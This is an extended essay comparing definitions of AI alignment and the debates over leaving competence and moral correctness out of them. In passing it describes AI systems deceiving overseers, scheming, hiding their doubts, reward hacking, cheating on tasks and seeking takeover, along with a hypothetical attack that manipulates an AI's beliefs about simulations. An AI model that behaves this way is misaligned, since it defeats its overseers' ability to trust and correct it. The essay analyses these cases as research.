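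This definition includes competence because it concerns what an agent does. Leike and colleagues describe an agent by its policy, the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action given everything it has done and observed so far. A policy solves the alignment problem if it produces behaviour that accords with the user's intentions. By this standard, the shopper who buys apples for H has failed, whatever their motives, because H prefers oranges. Leike and colleagues think a more capable agent is more likely to do something surprising that nobody intended, but may also behave in a more aligned way because it is better at avoiding unsafe states.

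Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found a way to define intent alignment by behaviour and still keep competence out of it. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, builds the definition in steps:

- An agent is *impact aligned* if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- Its *behavioural objective* is whatever it appears to be optimizing for, which a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour.
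- It is *intent aligned* if the best possible policy for that objective would be impact aligned.
- It is *capability robust* if it performs well on that objective even in situations unlike its training.

An agent that is both intent aligned and capability robust is impact aligned. The phrase "best possible policy" is meant to exclude mistakes. Suppose we watch the shopper on a hundred trips and conclude that their goal is to get whatever H wants. Someone who pursued that goal perfectly would bring home oranges, so the shopper is intent aligned, and the apples are a failure of capability robustness.

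The same device also counts some harmless machines as misaligned. A reader of the post asked about a weak robot that optimizes for beating its owner at chess. The robot just makes good moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug the owner's tea. After the exchange, Hubinger reworded the definition to refer to optimal policies. Under that wording, the weak robot isn't intent aligned either if the surest way to win is to drug the tea.

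Another reader doubted that anybody could say what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning is, and could not see in what sense a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI lacks capability robustness. Rohin Shah's more practical objection, in his newsletter, was that he expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between learning the right objective and learning to pursue it well. Replacing "trying" with "appears to be optimizing" therefore leaves much of the problem of interpretation unsolved.

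Hubinger's use of "we" makes a bigger difference. He defines misalignment by what people would judge to be bad, not by what the operator wants, so an AI that does exactly what a poisoner wants is misaligned, because most of us object to poisoning. Of the four things intent alignment leaves out, his definition clearly leaves out only competence. He doesn't specify who "we" are, or what happens when we disagree.

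### Whose intentions count

Leike and colleagues explicitly leave out what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, and when the agent should disobey. They consider only one agent and one user, because their method should work for any user, ethical theory or legal system, as long as there is enough feedback. This is a good reason to leave these questions out of a paper about a training method, but it also means that the method should work equally well for a user who wants to harm people.

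When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, it had to choose whose preferences to use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) adopted Leike and colleagues' aim of building models that act as users intend. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and to rank the model's own answers. They then trained a reward model on the rankings and GPT-3 to score well on it. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted.

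In a discussion headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is a mixture of people:

- The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.
- The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases.
- OpenAI's customers supplied prompts, and what they want may not be good for their own users. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

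"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" claims only to show that its technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. The paper says it is impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once, and it uses the user's inferred intention "for simplicity".

Ouyang and colleagues admitted that they treated misuse inconsistently. During training, their contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. The researchers left refusals to later work because whether a text is harmful depends on its use. For example, toxic text can be used to train a program that detects it. Because training put helpfulness first, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than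 a GPT-3 model of the same size when the prompt told it to be as biased as possible. We should expect this from a model aligned only with its user.

The researchers' measurements of alignment partly depended on competence. A model is honest if it says what it believes, but the researchers had no way to read a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. A model that sincerely repeats a popular misconception does as badly on such a test as one that lies. Their main measure was how often contractors preferred one model's answers to another's. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, but this doesn't show how much of the preference was due to the new model being more inclined to help and how much to it being better at helping.

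### Instructions, goals and values

A user's instructions may also conflict with the user's goals. Suppose H asks an assistant to book the 6 a.m. flight to a job interview, not realising that such an early start will leave H too tired to do well. There are four things we might ask of the assistant:

| | What H wants the AI to do | H's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI intends it** | It tries to book the 6 a.m. flight. | It tries to get H to the interview in good shape. |
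| **The AI achieves it** | H has a seat on the 6 a.m. flight. | H arrives in good shape. |

Christiano's definition belongs in the top left cell and Leike and colleagues' in the bottom left. Some researchers call the bottom row "outcome alignment", although they disagree about which column the term refers to. The bottom row is closer to what people ultimately care about, but it doesn't separate work on alignment from work on making AI more capable. The right column is arguably a special case of the left, since H may want the AI to work out H's true goals and pursue them. That is true of some operators, but others only want the AI to do a specific task, such as booking a flight.

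David Krueger, one of Leike's co-authors, ran into a similar ambiguity when he and a friend failed to notice that they were using "value aligned" in different senses. Krueger, in *Disambiguating alignment and related notions*, distinguishes several meanings by an AI's terminal values, the things that it values for their own sake:

- *Holistic alignment*: the AI and H have the same terminal values.
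- *Parochial alignment*: the AI's terminal values are to accomplish a particular task in accordance with H's preferences about that kind of task.
- *Sufficient alignment*: the AI could optimize its terminal values without creating a serious risk of existential catastrophe, as H understands the term.

A parochially aligned assistant that manages H's investments has to understand investing, but it needs no background values such as "don't kill anyone". It is useful as long as it can do only what an investment assistant is expected to do. If it became able to manipulate the stock market, it might do so. Krueger therefore thinks that a parochially aligned superintelligence would be unsafe by default, though limiting what it can do might make it safe. An AI whose terminal value is to maintain meaningful human control over the future might be sufficiently aligned without such limits.

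Holistic alignment is the most demanding of these, but it doesn't require H's values to be good. If H is cruel, a holistically aligned AI will be cruel too. One reader worried that an AI with H's values would want for itself whatever H wants for H. Krueger replied that he meant the AI would rank states of the world as H does, so if H wants H to have dinner, the AI also wants H to have dinner.

Krueger and Hubinger disagree about how to classify a trained AI that ends up with a goal its designers didn't give it. If this happens because the AI does a bad job of optimizing the right reward function, Krueger is willing to call it a capability problem and leave it out of alignment. Hubinger considers a model that deceives people in pursuit of the wrong goal a clear failure of intent alignment. Hubinger's classification seems better, because calling such a model incompetent suggests that more capability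 would help, when it might only make the model better at deceiving people.

Nate Soares of MIRI, in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, holds that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and much less of it is deciding what to point it at. The post *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes separate names for the two parts. "Aimability" means creating AI that does what its creator, developer, owner or user intends, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Aimability explicitly leaves out moral correctness, since it applies whether or not the intended behavior is good. Its definition also leaves open whose intentions prevail when those four parties disagree.

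### Limiting the problem to a takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the alignment problem narrowly, by the kind of disaster it involves. In a September 2025 talk at the University of Texas at Austin, he based the problem on the claims that superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do so. He focused on the second claim and on how to shape the AIs' motives. He acknowledged that "alignment" has come to cover much more, and said he chose this version because the stakes are high.

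The disaster Carlsmith had in mind was a violent and unmistakable robot rebellion, the kind people laugh at as science fiction. He set aside gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more work and decisions. The boundary is less sharp than it sounds, because he also included cases in which many AIs seek power without any plan to work together. He compared this to how humans came to dominate chimpanzees. When an audience member objected that humans had never risen up against chimpanzees in a single event, he agreed that the analogy has many limitations.

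In earlier notes, Carlsmith set out what it would take to solve the problem. People would have to build superintelligent agents, avoid a takeover that flagrantly goes against the intentions and interests of the designers and users, and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, some of them from these dangerous agents. An AI that people lock in a box and never talk to doesn't meet this standard, because nobody benefits from it. But an AI that shares none of our values could meet it, as long as people control it and get useful work out of it. Christiano's 2018 post classed that situation as control, not alignment. Carlsmith thinks that asking for alignment in some richer sense is conceptually unclear and needlessly ambitious, because it tempts people to demand an AI they would trust with unlimited power.

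His standard leaves out much misuse. If a group of people seize power with the help of AI and keep a meaningful share of it for their own ends, he does not count this as a full AI takeover, though he says it could be very bad. The standard partly includes competence, since an AI has to be able to deliver the benefits.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Rohin Shah had moved to Google DeepMind by April 2025, when he and many colleagues there published the company's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks largely according to who, if anyone, has bad intentions:

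- **Misuse:** a user intentionally gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

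The company's plan covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes, because mistakes involve no adversary. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and introducing it in stages, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work about as well for AI. They add that more capable AI makes fewer mistakes and that many people are already working on capability. As exceptions, they note that an AI might invent a dangerous technology without understanding the risk, and that military competition might lead a government to use AI where a single error could be disastrous.

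They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create. They count most conflicts among many people and many AIs as structural risks. They still expect alignment techniques to help indirectly, by letting governments require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

These four areas correspond fairly closely to Christiano's scheme, except that "knowingly" is much broader than it sounds. For Shah and colleagues, an AI knows about a harm if the reason for it lies in the AI or its training, even if the AI cannot put that reason into words. In one of their examples, training rewards a share-trading AI for making money and punishes it only when it gets caught trading on inside information, and the AI comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. They count this AI as misaligned,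 but under Christiano's definition it could be an aligned AI that made a moral error.

The broader usage lets researchers look for misalignment by examining the model and its training, without studying its surroundings. If an AI makes a joke about death because nobody told it that the user is at a funeral, the cause is outside the AI, so the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. Other cases are harder to sort. Shah and colleagues call it a mistake when an AI fails to recognise sarcasm and recommends glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, but they call it misalignment when a lending program is biased against minority applicants, even though both flaws seem to be in the model.

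The definitions also differ on whether misuse is a technical problem. Suppose a hacker asks an AI to help attack a power grid and the AI does its best. If the hacker is the operator, the AI is intent-aligned, and preventing the attack is a separate problem. Shah and colleagues use the developer's intent as their standard, so the attack is a safety failure that the developer should prevent. Their methods include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, restricting access to dangerous abilities and protecting the model from theft.

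This choice leaves a gap. Misuse and misalignment both require harm that goes against the developer's intent, so if the developer means harm and the AI obeys, the result counts as neither. It might count as a structural risk, but only if changing the developer's behaviour would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues address misuse and misalignment in one plan, but preventing one can conflict with preventing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think alignment doesn't have to have this effect. Ouyang and colleagues had already warned that a model better at following its users' intentions is also easier to misuse.

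### The definitions compared

The table shows how each definition treats the four things that Christiano's leaves out. Hubinger's row is for intent alignment and DeepMind's is for misalignment.

| Definition | Whose intentions or judgment | Knowledge and ability | Moral correctness | Misuse | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The operator | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
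| Leike and colleagues | One user | Included | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Hubinger | "We" | Left out, as capability robustness | Included, if "we" judge well | Included | Not discussed |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The user, as contractors understood them | Included in the measurements | Left open | Left out of training, included in final tests | Left open |
| Krueger, holistic and parochial | H | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
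| Krueger, sufficient | H | Left out | Only existential risk counts | Only existential risk counts | Left out |
| Carlsmith | Designers and users | Partly included | Left out | Left out, unless AIs take over | Gradual disempowerment left out |
| Shah and colleagues at DeepMind | The developer | Left out, as mistakes | Left out | A separate area, but in the plan | Left out, as structural risk |

### Definitions published in 2026

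*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the newest edition of a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It treats misalignment as a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. It sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so the report groups failures of ability with failures of motive.

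*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which an AI stops working as intended without being misaligned. It says people could lose control of AI through either, and so gives mistakes more weight than Shah and colleagues do. It warns that pure malfunctions in AI are poorly understood, hard to predict and potentially large in scale. The point about scale is a fair challenge to DeepMind's argument from human mistakes, because a tired engineer makes an error at one power station, while a flaw in a widely used model could appear at hundreds on the same day.

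Others have moved away from the narrow approach. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) counts competence as part of alignment, where competence means the knowledge, skills and behaviour a model needs for its purpose. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find the same idea in much of machine learning, including InstructGPT, and call it "task reliability". On this view, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. They contrast task reliability with "social judiciousness", which means not creating or worsening harmful trends in society, and with "takeover avoidance", which is close to Carlsmith's concern.

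Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete, so improving alignment in one sense can set it back in another. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up improves task reliability and may limit the spread of misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which could help a misaligned AI scheme against the people overseeing it. If they are right, a company that reports progress on "alignment" could be describing a change that someone worried about an AI takeover would consider a setback. Their argument has not yet been backed by measurements. Jha and colleagues suggest that researchers test how often training that reduces such errors also strengthens the abilities a model would need for scheming.

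## Leaving out knowledge and ability

An AI's honest mistake can do as much harm as a hostile act, so leaving competence out of alignment needs a justification. Christiano argued that a definition covering everything an AI needs to know would take in nearly every field of research. Rohin Shah argued that an AI which means well is unlikely to do anything terrible, so its motives are the urgent part of the problem. A third argument is that ordinary AI research already makes systems more competent, so safety researchers can do more good by working on something else. These arguments are independent of one another, and Vanessa Kosoy and Wei Dai have attacked different ones.

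### Physics research as alignment research

Christiano argued that if we call an AI aligned when running it leads to good outcomes in the long run, then alignment research includes basically all research on threats to human survival, including progress in fundamental physics. In his example, an AI might one day carry out a high-energy physics experiment that accidentally causes a catastrophe. Physicists could lower the risk by finding out which experiments are dangerous and making sure that the AI knows. Their work would improve the outcome of running the AI, so it would be alignment research by this definition.

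He points out that a perfectly safe AI, which nobody is going to build, would need a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might turn out to matter. He counts the work of making an AI competent enough to avoid a particular class of mistakes as part of "AI safety", and reserves "alignment" for what the AI is trying to do.

Dai proposed limiting the broad definition to problems that AI makes much worse or that might be best solved by some feature of an AI's design. This excludes most physics problems, but perhaps not Christiano's own example, because an AI that runs experiments faster than physicists can check them makes the danger worse.

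The physics argument works against defining alignment by outcomes, but it doesn't justify everything Christiano leaves out. An AI's knowledge of its operator has much more to do with AI than particle physics does, and a definition could easily include knowledge of the operator's tastes while excluding knowledge of how particles behave. To leave out both, Christiano needs a reason to think that ignorance of the operator is a less pressing problem than bad motives.

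### Two ways to divide the problem

Shah supplied that reason by comparing two ways of dividing the work. In the definition–optimization decomposition, researchers first state exactly what behaviour they want from an AI and then work out how to obtain it. They often imagine the first step as writing a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and the second as building a machine that maximizes its expected score. Shah read Christiano's 2018 post as proposing a motivation–competence decomposition instead, in which researchers first build an AI that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

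The difference appears when something goes slightly wrong. If H wants a machine to tidy the house, and its designer awards a point for every clear surface, the machine will bin the chipped mug that H treasures, and then the medicines on the bedside table. A more powerful machine will do this faster and more thoroughly, since its score doesn't penalise throwing things away. An assistant who is trying to help may also throw away the mug, but will probably stop at the medicines and wonder whether H needs them.

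Shah expects this pattern to hold generally. A small error in the definition can cause very bad results once a powerful machine optimizes for it, whereas incompetence in a well-meaning AI probably causes small problems. He is hopeful that slightly wrong motives would not make a huge difference either, though he admits this depends on what "slightly" means.

He had other reasons to favour the decomposition. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. So at least one kind of mind already has the motivation that the first half of the problem calls for. The decomposition also leaves room for people and AI to communicate during the work. Finally, researchers had spent a long time modelling AI as a maximizer of expected utility, with many negative results and few positive ones.

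He conceded that his preferred division was imprecise and that little work had been done on it. He also suspected that many researchers would expect any sufficiently intelligent system to act as if it were maximizing some utility function, which would bring back the old problems, but he did not find that view convincing.

In Shah's picture, much of the safety comes from the AI asking questions. Researchers model this mathematically as an "assistance game", in which a machine helps a person without knowing the person's goals. The machine keeps a range of guesses about what the person wants and gathers information to narrow them down. Shah later suggested that an intent-aligned AI would do the same without its designers having to specify the guesses, because finding out what people care about is part of trying to help them. If it also checks with its operator before doing anything unusual and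 irreversible, its ignorance will usually lead it to ask a question rather than cause a disaster.

Dai doubted that an ignorant AI would know when to ask. No action is reversible in every detail, so calling an action reversible means that we could undo the consequences that matter, and which consequences matter depends on what we value. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering, for example, might think that stopping humanity from colonizing space mattered most, and that any resources spent on something else were lost for good. An AI that knew very little about H's values could not tell which of its actions were irreversible.

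The researcher Alex Turner answered that an AI may need to know very little about H's values for this purpose. His method penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, and he reported that in his experiments the AI behaved cautiously even when those goals were chosen at random. Shah suggested letting the AI take on new kinds of task gradually, while people remained very reluctant to approve anything with large effects.

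Either might help, but Dai also worried that people do not always give safe answers. He compared a human to a badly designed AI that has passed tests on a narrow range of questions and may fail on others. An AI that consults us about a strange and momentous choice would have to break it into smaller questions that we can handle, which takes skill. This is a fair point. Shah's argument still requires some competence, because the AI needs enough judgment to notice an important decision and ask about it sensibly.

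### Where extra effort makes a difference

The argument from ordinary research is that competence should be a low priority for safety researchers, because one more of them would add little to it. Customers stop paying for an AI that blunders, so companies have a strong incentive to make their systems more competent, and most machine learning research already serves that aim. More competence can also add danger, since a system too weak to do much cannot threaten humanity, whatever its motives. This may be why Christiano's 2019 diagram shows no tax on competence, which developers would pay for anyway. In his comments on the diagram, Shah added that researchers may still need verification, transparency and adversarial training to make sure that an AI's motives hold up.

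However, an AI's abilities can improve at different rates. Christiano wanted AI to become better at diplomacy, reflection, designing institutions and philosophy relative to physical technology, social manipulation and logistics, but nothing guarantees that the market will produce that balance. If an AI learns to invent new chemicals before it learns to foresee their effects, it becomes more competent but also more likely to poison somebody by accident.

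Dai raised a similar worry about an AI that reaches human level in general but understands people less well than a human assistant does. Dai expected such an AI to have to refuse many requests or make many more mistakes. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that determine how dangerous an assistant is, and that an AI at that level might not understand users any worse than a human does.

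*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further and classes safety and alignment themselves as AI capabilities, but denies that they will be solved on their own. On that view, we cannot infer from general progress that the abilities that prevent harm will arrive in time.

### Kosoy's hostile simulator

Kosoy argued against the idea that a well-meaning AI makes mostly small mistakes. In her example, an AI called Alpha sincerely wants to help its user. To act well, it needs beliefs about its situation, including whether it is running inside a simulation. Elsewhere, a hostile superintelligence called Beta creates simulations of Alpha's situation in which the user would approve of some drastic action. If Alpha decides that it is probably in one of these simulations, it may take the action. But if Alpha is actually in the real world, the result is irreversible and serves Beta's purposes. Kosoy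 calls this an "acausal attack" because Beta influences our world only through Alpha's beliefs.

The case is unusual, but the same problem can arise in more ordinary ones. More intelligence makes an AI's honest mistakes worse unless the AI also becomes better at avoiding false beliefs. A clumsy helper that acts on a false belief will probably fail at whatever it attempts, while a brilliant one can turn the same belief into a sophisticated plan and carry it out.

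Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if developers were training the AI to accept correction. He argued that it would be hard to call Alpha intent-aligned if it could predict that the user would say no. Kosoy answered that Alpha might predict a yes, because the user in the simulated world would say yes. Even asking the real user would offer no protection if somebody was manipulating them into saying yes and Alpha's belief in the simulation had disabled its defences against manipulation.

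Kosoy would restrict the AI's starting assumptions so that it treats some courses of action as safe in the short term, such as leaving the world alone and asking the user a limited kind of question. Beta then cannot make Alpha act without consulting anyone. Kosoy granted that the right assumptions would also rescue an intent-aligned AI, but said that its safety would then come entirely from those assumptions. Shah replied that Kosoy's approach depends on assumptions in the same way.

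He was right about that, but her objection remains. Somebody has to find the right assumptions, and under Christiano's definition this work is part of competence, which is supposed to be able to wait.

They also disagreed about how to set priorities. Shah saw no argument that such an error was more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal, and noted that the first very capable AIs might never think about simulations. Kosoy answered that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if the damage would be great and solving it might take a long time. Researchers had no standard tools for this risk, and those who had thought about it had not found an easy answer.

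An aligned AI could also cause a catastrophe in a less exotic way, by building an unaligned successor by mistake. Christiano himself listed this risk in 2018, and Shah acknowledged it as an exception to his claim that honest mistakes rarely cause extinction. The exception is awkward because an AI that designs its successor faces the same alignment problem that people face now. Its good intentions will not help much unless it is also good at alignment research, so it needs at least that ability before it designs a successor.

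### Two machines for reading coins

Shah defended his priorities with an example about coins. Somebody will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you must say whether it came up heads more often than tails. You can't see the flips, but you can try to build one of two machines. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreading each flip. Machine B reads every flip perfectly, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

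Machine A identifies the majority correctly about 97% of the time. A single misreading can change its answer only when the flips split 11 to 10, which happens in about 34% of cases, and even then A is wrong less than 10% of the time. With a wider margin, it is hardly ever wrong. B is always right if you finish it, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it and would otherwise have to guess, so relying on B gives you the right answer 75% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). B would be the better choice only if your chance of finishing it were above about 93%.

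Shah offered the example only to show that a flawed method can beat a perfect one that may come too late, and it does show this. But A does so well because the task forgives its errors. The comparison changes if a single misreading is fatal:

| What counts as success | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the majority of 21 flips | 97% | 75% |
| Reading all of 21 flips correctly | 81% | 50% |
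| Reading all of 100 flips correctly | 37% | 50% |

When every reading has to be right, A does worse than B over 69 or more flips. A widely used AI makes far more than 69 decisions, though very few of them could be fatal.

The example also assumes that A's misreadings are independent and happen at a known rate. An adversary like Beta would instead choose to err on the one flip that decides a close count. The example assumes too that you can build only one machine, whereas a research field can work on both.

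### Whether the two halves come apart

Dividing a problem helps if people can solve the parts separately and then combine the solutions. Dai argued that the motivation–competence decomposition fails this test. The human imitation in his oracle example solves the motivation half, but it is no more capable than the person it copies, and there is no general way to make it more capable without risking the good motives of the whole system. With the other decomposition, someone who found the right utility function could reuse it in each improved maximizer.

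Shah accepted as a drawback that nobody can describe a solution to the motivation problem precisely enough for others to work on competence without knowing the solution's details. He hoped to solve motivation first, which he thought would deal with most of the danger, and leave competence for later.

Christiano doubted that the rival division was any cleaner. He said that even AIXI, a simple theoretical design for an agent that maximizes reward, can put a lot of effort into things other than reward, in cases where it seems to "know" that its actions won't bring any. He did not think it explained much to say that AIXI has the right objective and merely makes errors. He also expected that the AI systems people build would not consist of a definition and an optimizer.

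Language models support his point, since an engineer cannot directly insert a utility function into them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says that large models of this kind are not optimizers by nature. Developers have to train them both to act as optimizers and to follow human intent, and Anthropic considers it unclear which will prove more robust as models grow. This counts against the definition–optimization decomposition, but it gives Shah's position little support either, because the same training produces both motives and abilities.

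Training an AI to be aligned may even damage its competence. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that an AI rewarded for being certain that it should align with humans might suppress philosophical reasoning that raises doubts, and so become worse at philosophy. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them. The post gives an argument rather than an experiment, but if it is correct, developers cannot always fix an AI's motives first and improve its thinking afterwards.

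Kosoy tried out the division on her own design for an AI that learns what its user wants by asking questions. She listed the design's features, including ways to cope with users who don't answer, who contradict themselves or whose preferences change, and asked which were necessary for intent alignment, since she could not tell. Shah replied that several items on the list were proposed methods rather than features, that an AI trying to help would develop most of the rest by itself, and that one might fall outside intent alignment. He was unsure what three of the others were about. Kosoy said she did not understand his answer.

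If two specialists cannot sort a list like this, the decomposition does not yet give engineers much guidance on what to build. It can still help diagnose a failure, as with the models that cheated even though they could describe what the user wanted.

### Whether competence has taken care of itself

AI systems have become far more capable since 2018, as Christiano and Shah expected. It is less clear that their reliability has improved as much, partly because of the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured. According to Anthropic's post on the same study, users cannot fix this simply by setting a larger reasoning budget, which made errors only modestly more coherent. However, the study measured the pattern of errors rather than the harm they cause.

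*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website in July 2026, called for a way to measure a related fault. The fault occurs when an AI tries to comply with a cooperative user but interprets or carries out the request in a bad way. The proposed measure differs from a success rate because how an AI reaches a goal can matter as much as whether it does. This looks like a call to measure honest mistakes, though the essay also connects the fault with reward hacking, where the AI often isn't trying to do what the user wants.

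Companies have good reason to fix faults that users notice. If an AI agent keeps sending refunds to the wrong customers, somebody will complain, and the developer can soon test a fix. That process works badly for rare, irreversible errors, the kind Kosoy had in mind.

Kosoy and Shah argued about this using the example of bridges, some of which have collapsed because of resonance, when small forces arrive in rhythm and build up. Shah thought that confidence in safety often comes from tests. He said that designers who had never thought of resonance would have left it out of their assumptions and proved a dangerous bridge safe. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the basic equations of motion, so a proof from realistic assumptions about the forces on a bridge would cover it even if nobody had thought of it. She thought trial and error was fine for familiar or low-stakes work, but that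 the stakes are too high to rely on it when sending a spaceship to Mars or building a superintelligent AI. There, engineers need theory to know what they can conclude from their tests.

Kosoy has continued to work on such a theory. She hopes people will eventually build superintelligence using an approach called computational superimitation, or a later version of it, but only after researchers have developed the theory much further and extensively validated its assumptions.

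## Leaving out moral correctness

Christiano's definition covers trying to do the right thing but not working out what the right thing is, so he treats a moral error like any other honest mistake. An assistant who wrongs somebody with the best of intentions knew too little about ethics, just as the assistant who strips the varnish off H's table knew too little about polish.

This exclusion covers two different failures. An AI may get wrong a moral question that its operator would have wanted it to get right, as when Wei Dai's imagined AI fails to realise that the people it simulates can suffer. Or the operator may want something wrong, and the AI may help bring it about. More knowledge would fix the first failure but not necessarily the second. The boundary between the two depends on what it means for the operator to want something.

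### Three senses of "what H wants"

Suppose H asks an assistant to buy veal for dinner. In an exchange with Dai, Christiano separated three things that someone in the assistant's position might care about:

- What H *currently wants*, in a narrow sense. H wants veal.
- What H *actually wants*, in some idealized sense. If H would be appalled to learn how farmers raise the calves, H may not actually want veal.
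- What is *good*, as moral realists understand it. Moral realists believe that moral questions have true answers, whatever anybody thinks. If eating veal is wrong, it is wrong even if H would still want it after a lifetime of reflection.

Christiano uses "what H wants" in a slightly idealized sense, and he argued that ordinary English already does the same. If a helper who was trying to get him what he wanted failed to mention a fact that would have completely changed his mind, most people would say the helper had made a mistake. Working out how to idealize what H wants is therefore part of the alignment problem, and the definition leaves out only whether an idealized H would want good things.

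Dai thought he had probably understood this once and then forgotten it. He expected other readers to make the same mistake, because people normally use both "want" and "values" for their present understanding of what they want. Another reader asked how Christiano defined the idealization, and whether it resembled "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's older idea of what people would want if they had unlimited intelligence, information and time to think. The 2018 post doesn't define it, although the assistant's behavior depends on how much idealization is meant. The assistant might only mention the calves before going to the shop, or, if H's wants are heavily idealized, refuse to buy the veal because of the opinions of a wiser H who will never exist.

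Dai also suspected that the idealized sense made the problem look easier than it might be. Christiano had described the task as helping people's values evolve in the way those people want. Dai compared this with mathematics, where mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs will change but mostly want to end up with true ones. If moral realism is correct, H's plan for moral growth can itself be a mistake. H might say, "I want to find out what I truly value by doing X. Please help me." Dai argued that if there are no moral facts, the AI can only check whether H really wants to do X. If there are moral facts, the AI could also check whether X is likely to lead H to them, and warn H if it isn't.

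Christiano could not see how the truth or falsity of moral realism would ever change whether an AI is adequate. He argued that people can also be wrong about their own idealized preferences, and that someone can want their values to converge on the moral truth. If anything, he thought realism made the problem easier, because people could check their errors against a fixed truth. Dai agreed that realism might make it easier in some ways, but thought the problem was harder once it included working out which account of morality is correct. Christiano's reply works for an operator who wants to be right, but it is weaker for one who would still be cruel after any amount of reflection. An AI could faithfully serve that operator's idealized preferences, and a realist would still say it was aiming at the wrong thing.

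### The claim about urgency

Christiano left moral errors out of the definition because he thought that many of the extra problems they would add were much less urgent and that they would need different techniques. Dai agreed that separating motivation from competence could be useful, but he did not think that all the urgent problems fell under motivation. He gave two examples that Christiano's definition puts under competence: helping people to understand their own values better, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai also said that using "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel that he was agreeing to Christiano's priorities, even when everyone in the conversation knew which definition was in use.

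Christiano gave way on this. He said that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have written the sentence containing the two reasons. He did not find it obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems it left out. He still wanted a separate name for it, so that people could compare the problems and disagree about their importance. (He also denied having moved anything. Rob Bensinger had suggested several definitions to him in 2017, and as far as he could remember none of them included defending people's values against manipulation.)

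He still believed the claim, though he had withdrawn it from the argument about definitions. In the same discussion he explained that his earlier figure of "10x worse" referred to the cost-effectiveness of working on the corruption of human values, not to how much was at stake. Rohin Shah said he would probably keep defending the view that motivation contains the most urgent part of the problem. Shah liked the idea of presenting the decomposition without that implication, but suspected this would be hard.

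### Who keeps the word

Setting urgency aside, Dai and Christiano still disagreed about which problem should be called "alignment". Christiano proposed that when a term is split in two, the narrower meaning should keep the old word if most people who use the word already mean that. He believed that nearly everyone who wrote about alignment, including the people at MIRI, meant pointing an AI in the right direction. If that were renamed "motivation", as Dai wanted, writers would have to replace "alignment" almost everywhere it appeared. The broad problem had an older name, "beneficial AI".

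Dai answered that MIRI had adopted "alignment" apparently as an exact synonym for "Friendliness", which had included working out what users really value. If H misunderstands his own values and asks for something harmful, an AI that tries to provide it is aligned in Christiano's sense but not in MIRI's, which requires the AI to pursue beneficial goals. Christiano replied that doing what H wants is itself a beneficial goal. That is easier to accept for H's idealized wants than for his current ones, and this part of the disagreement turned out to be largely a misunderstanding about the word "want".

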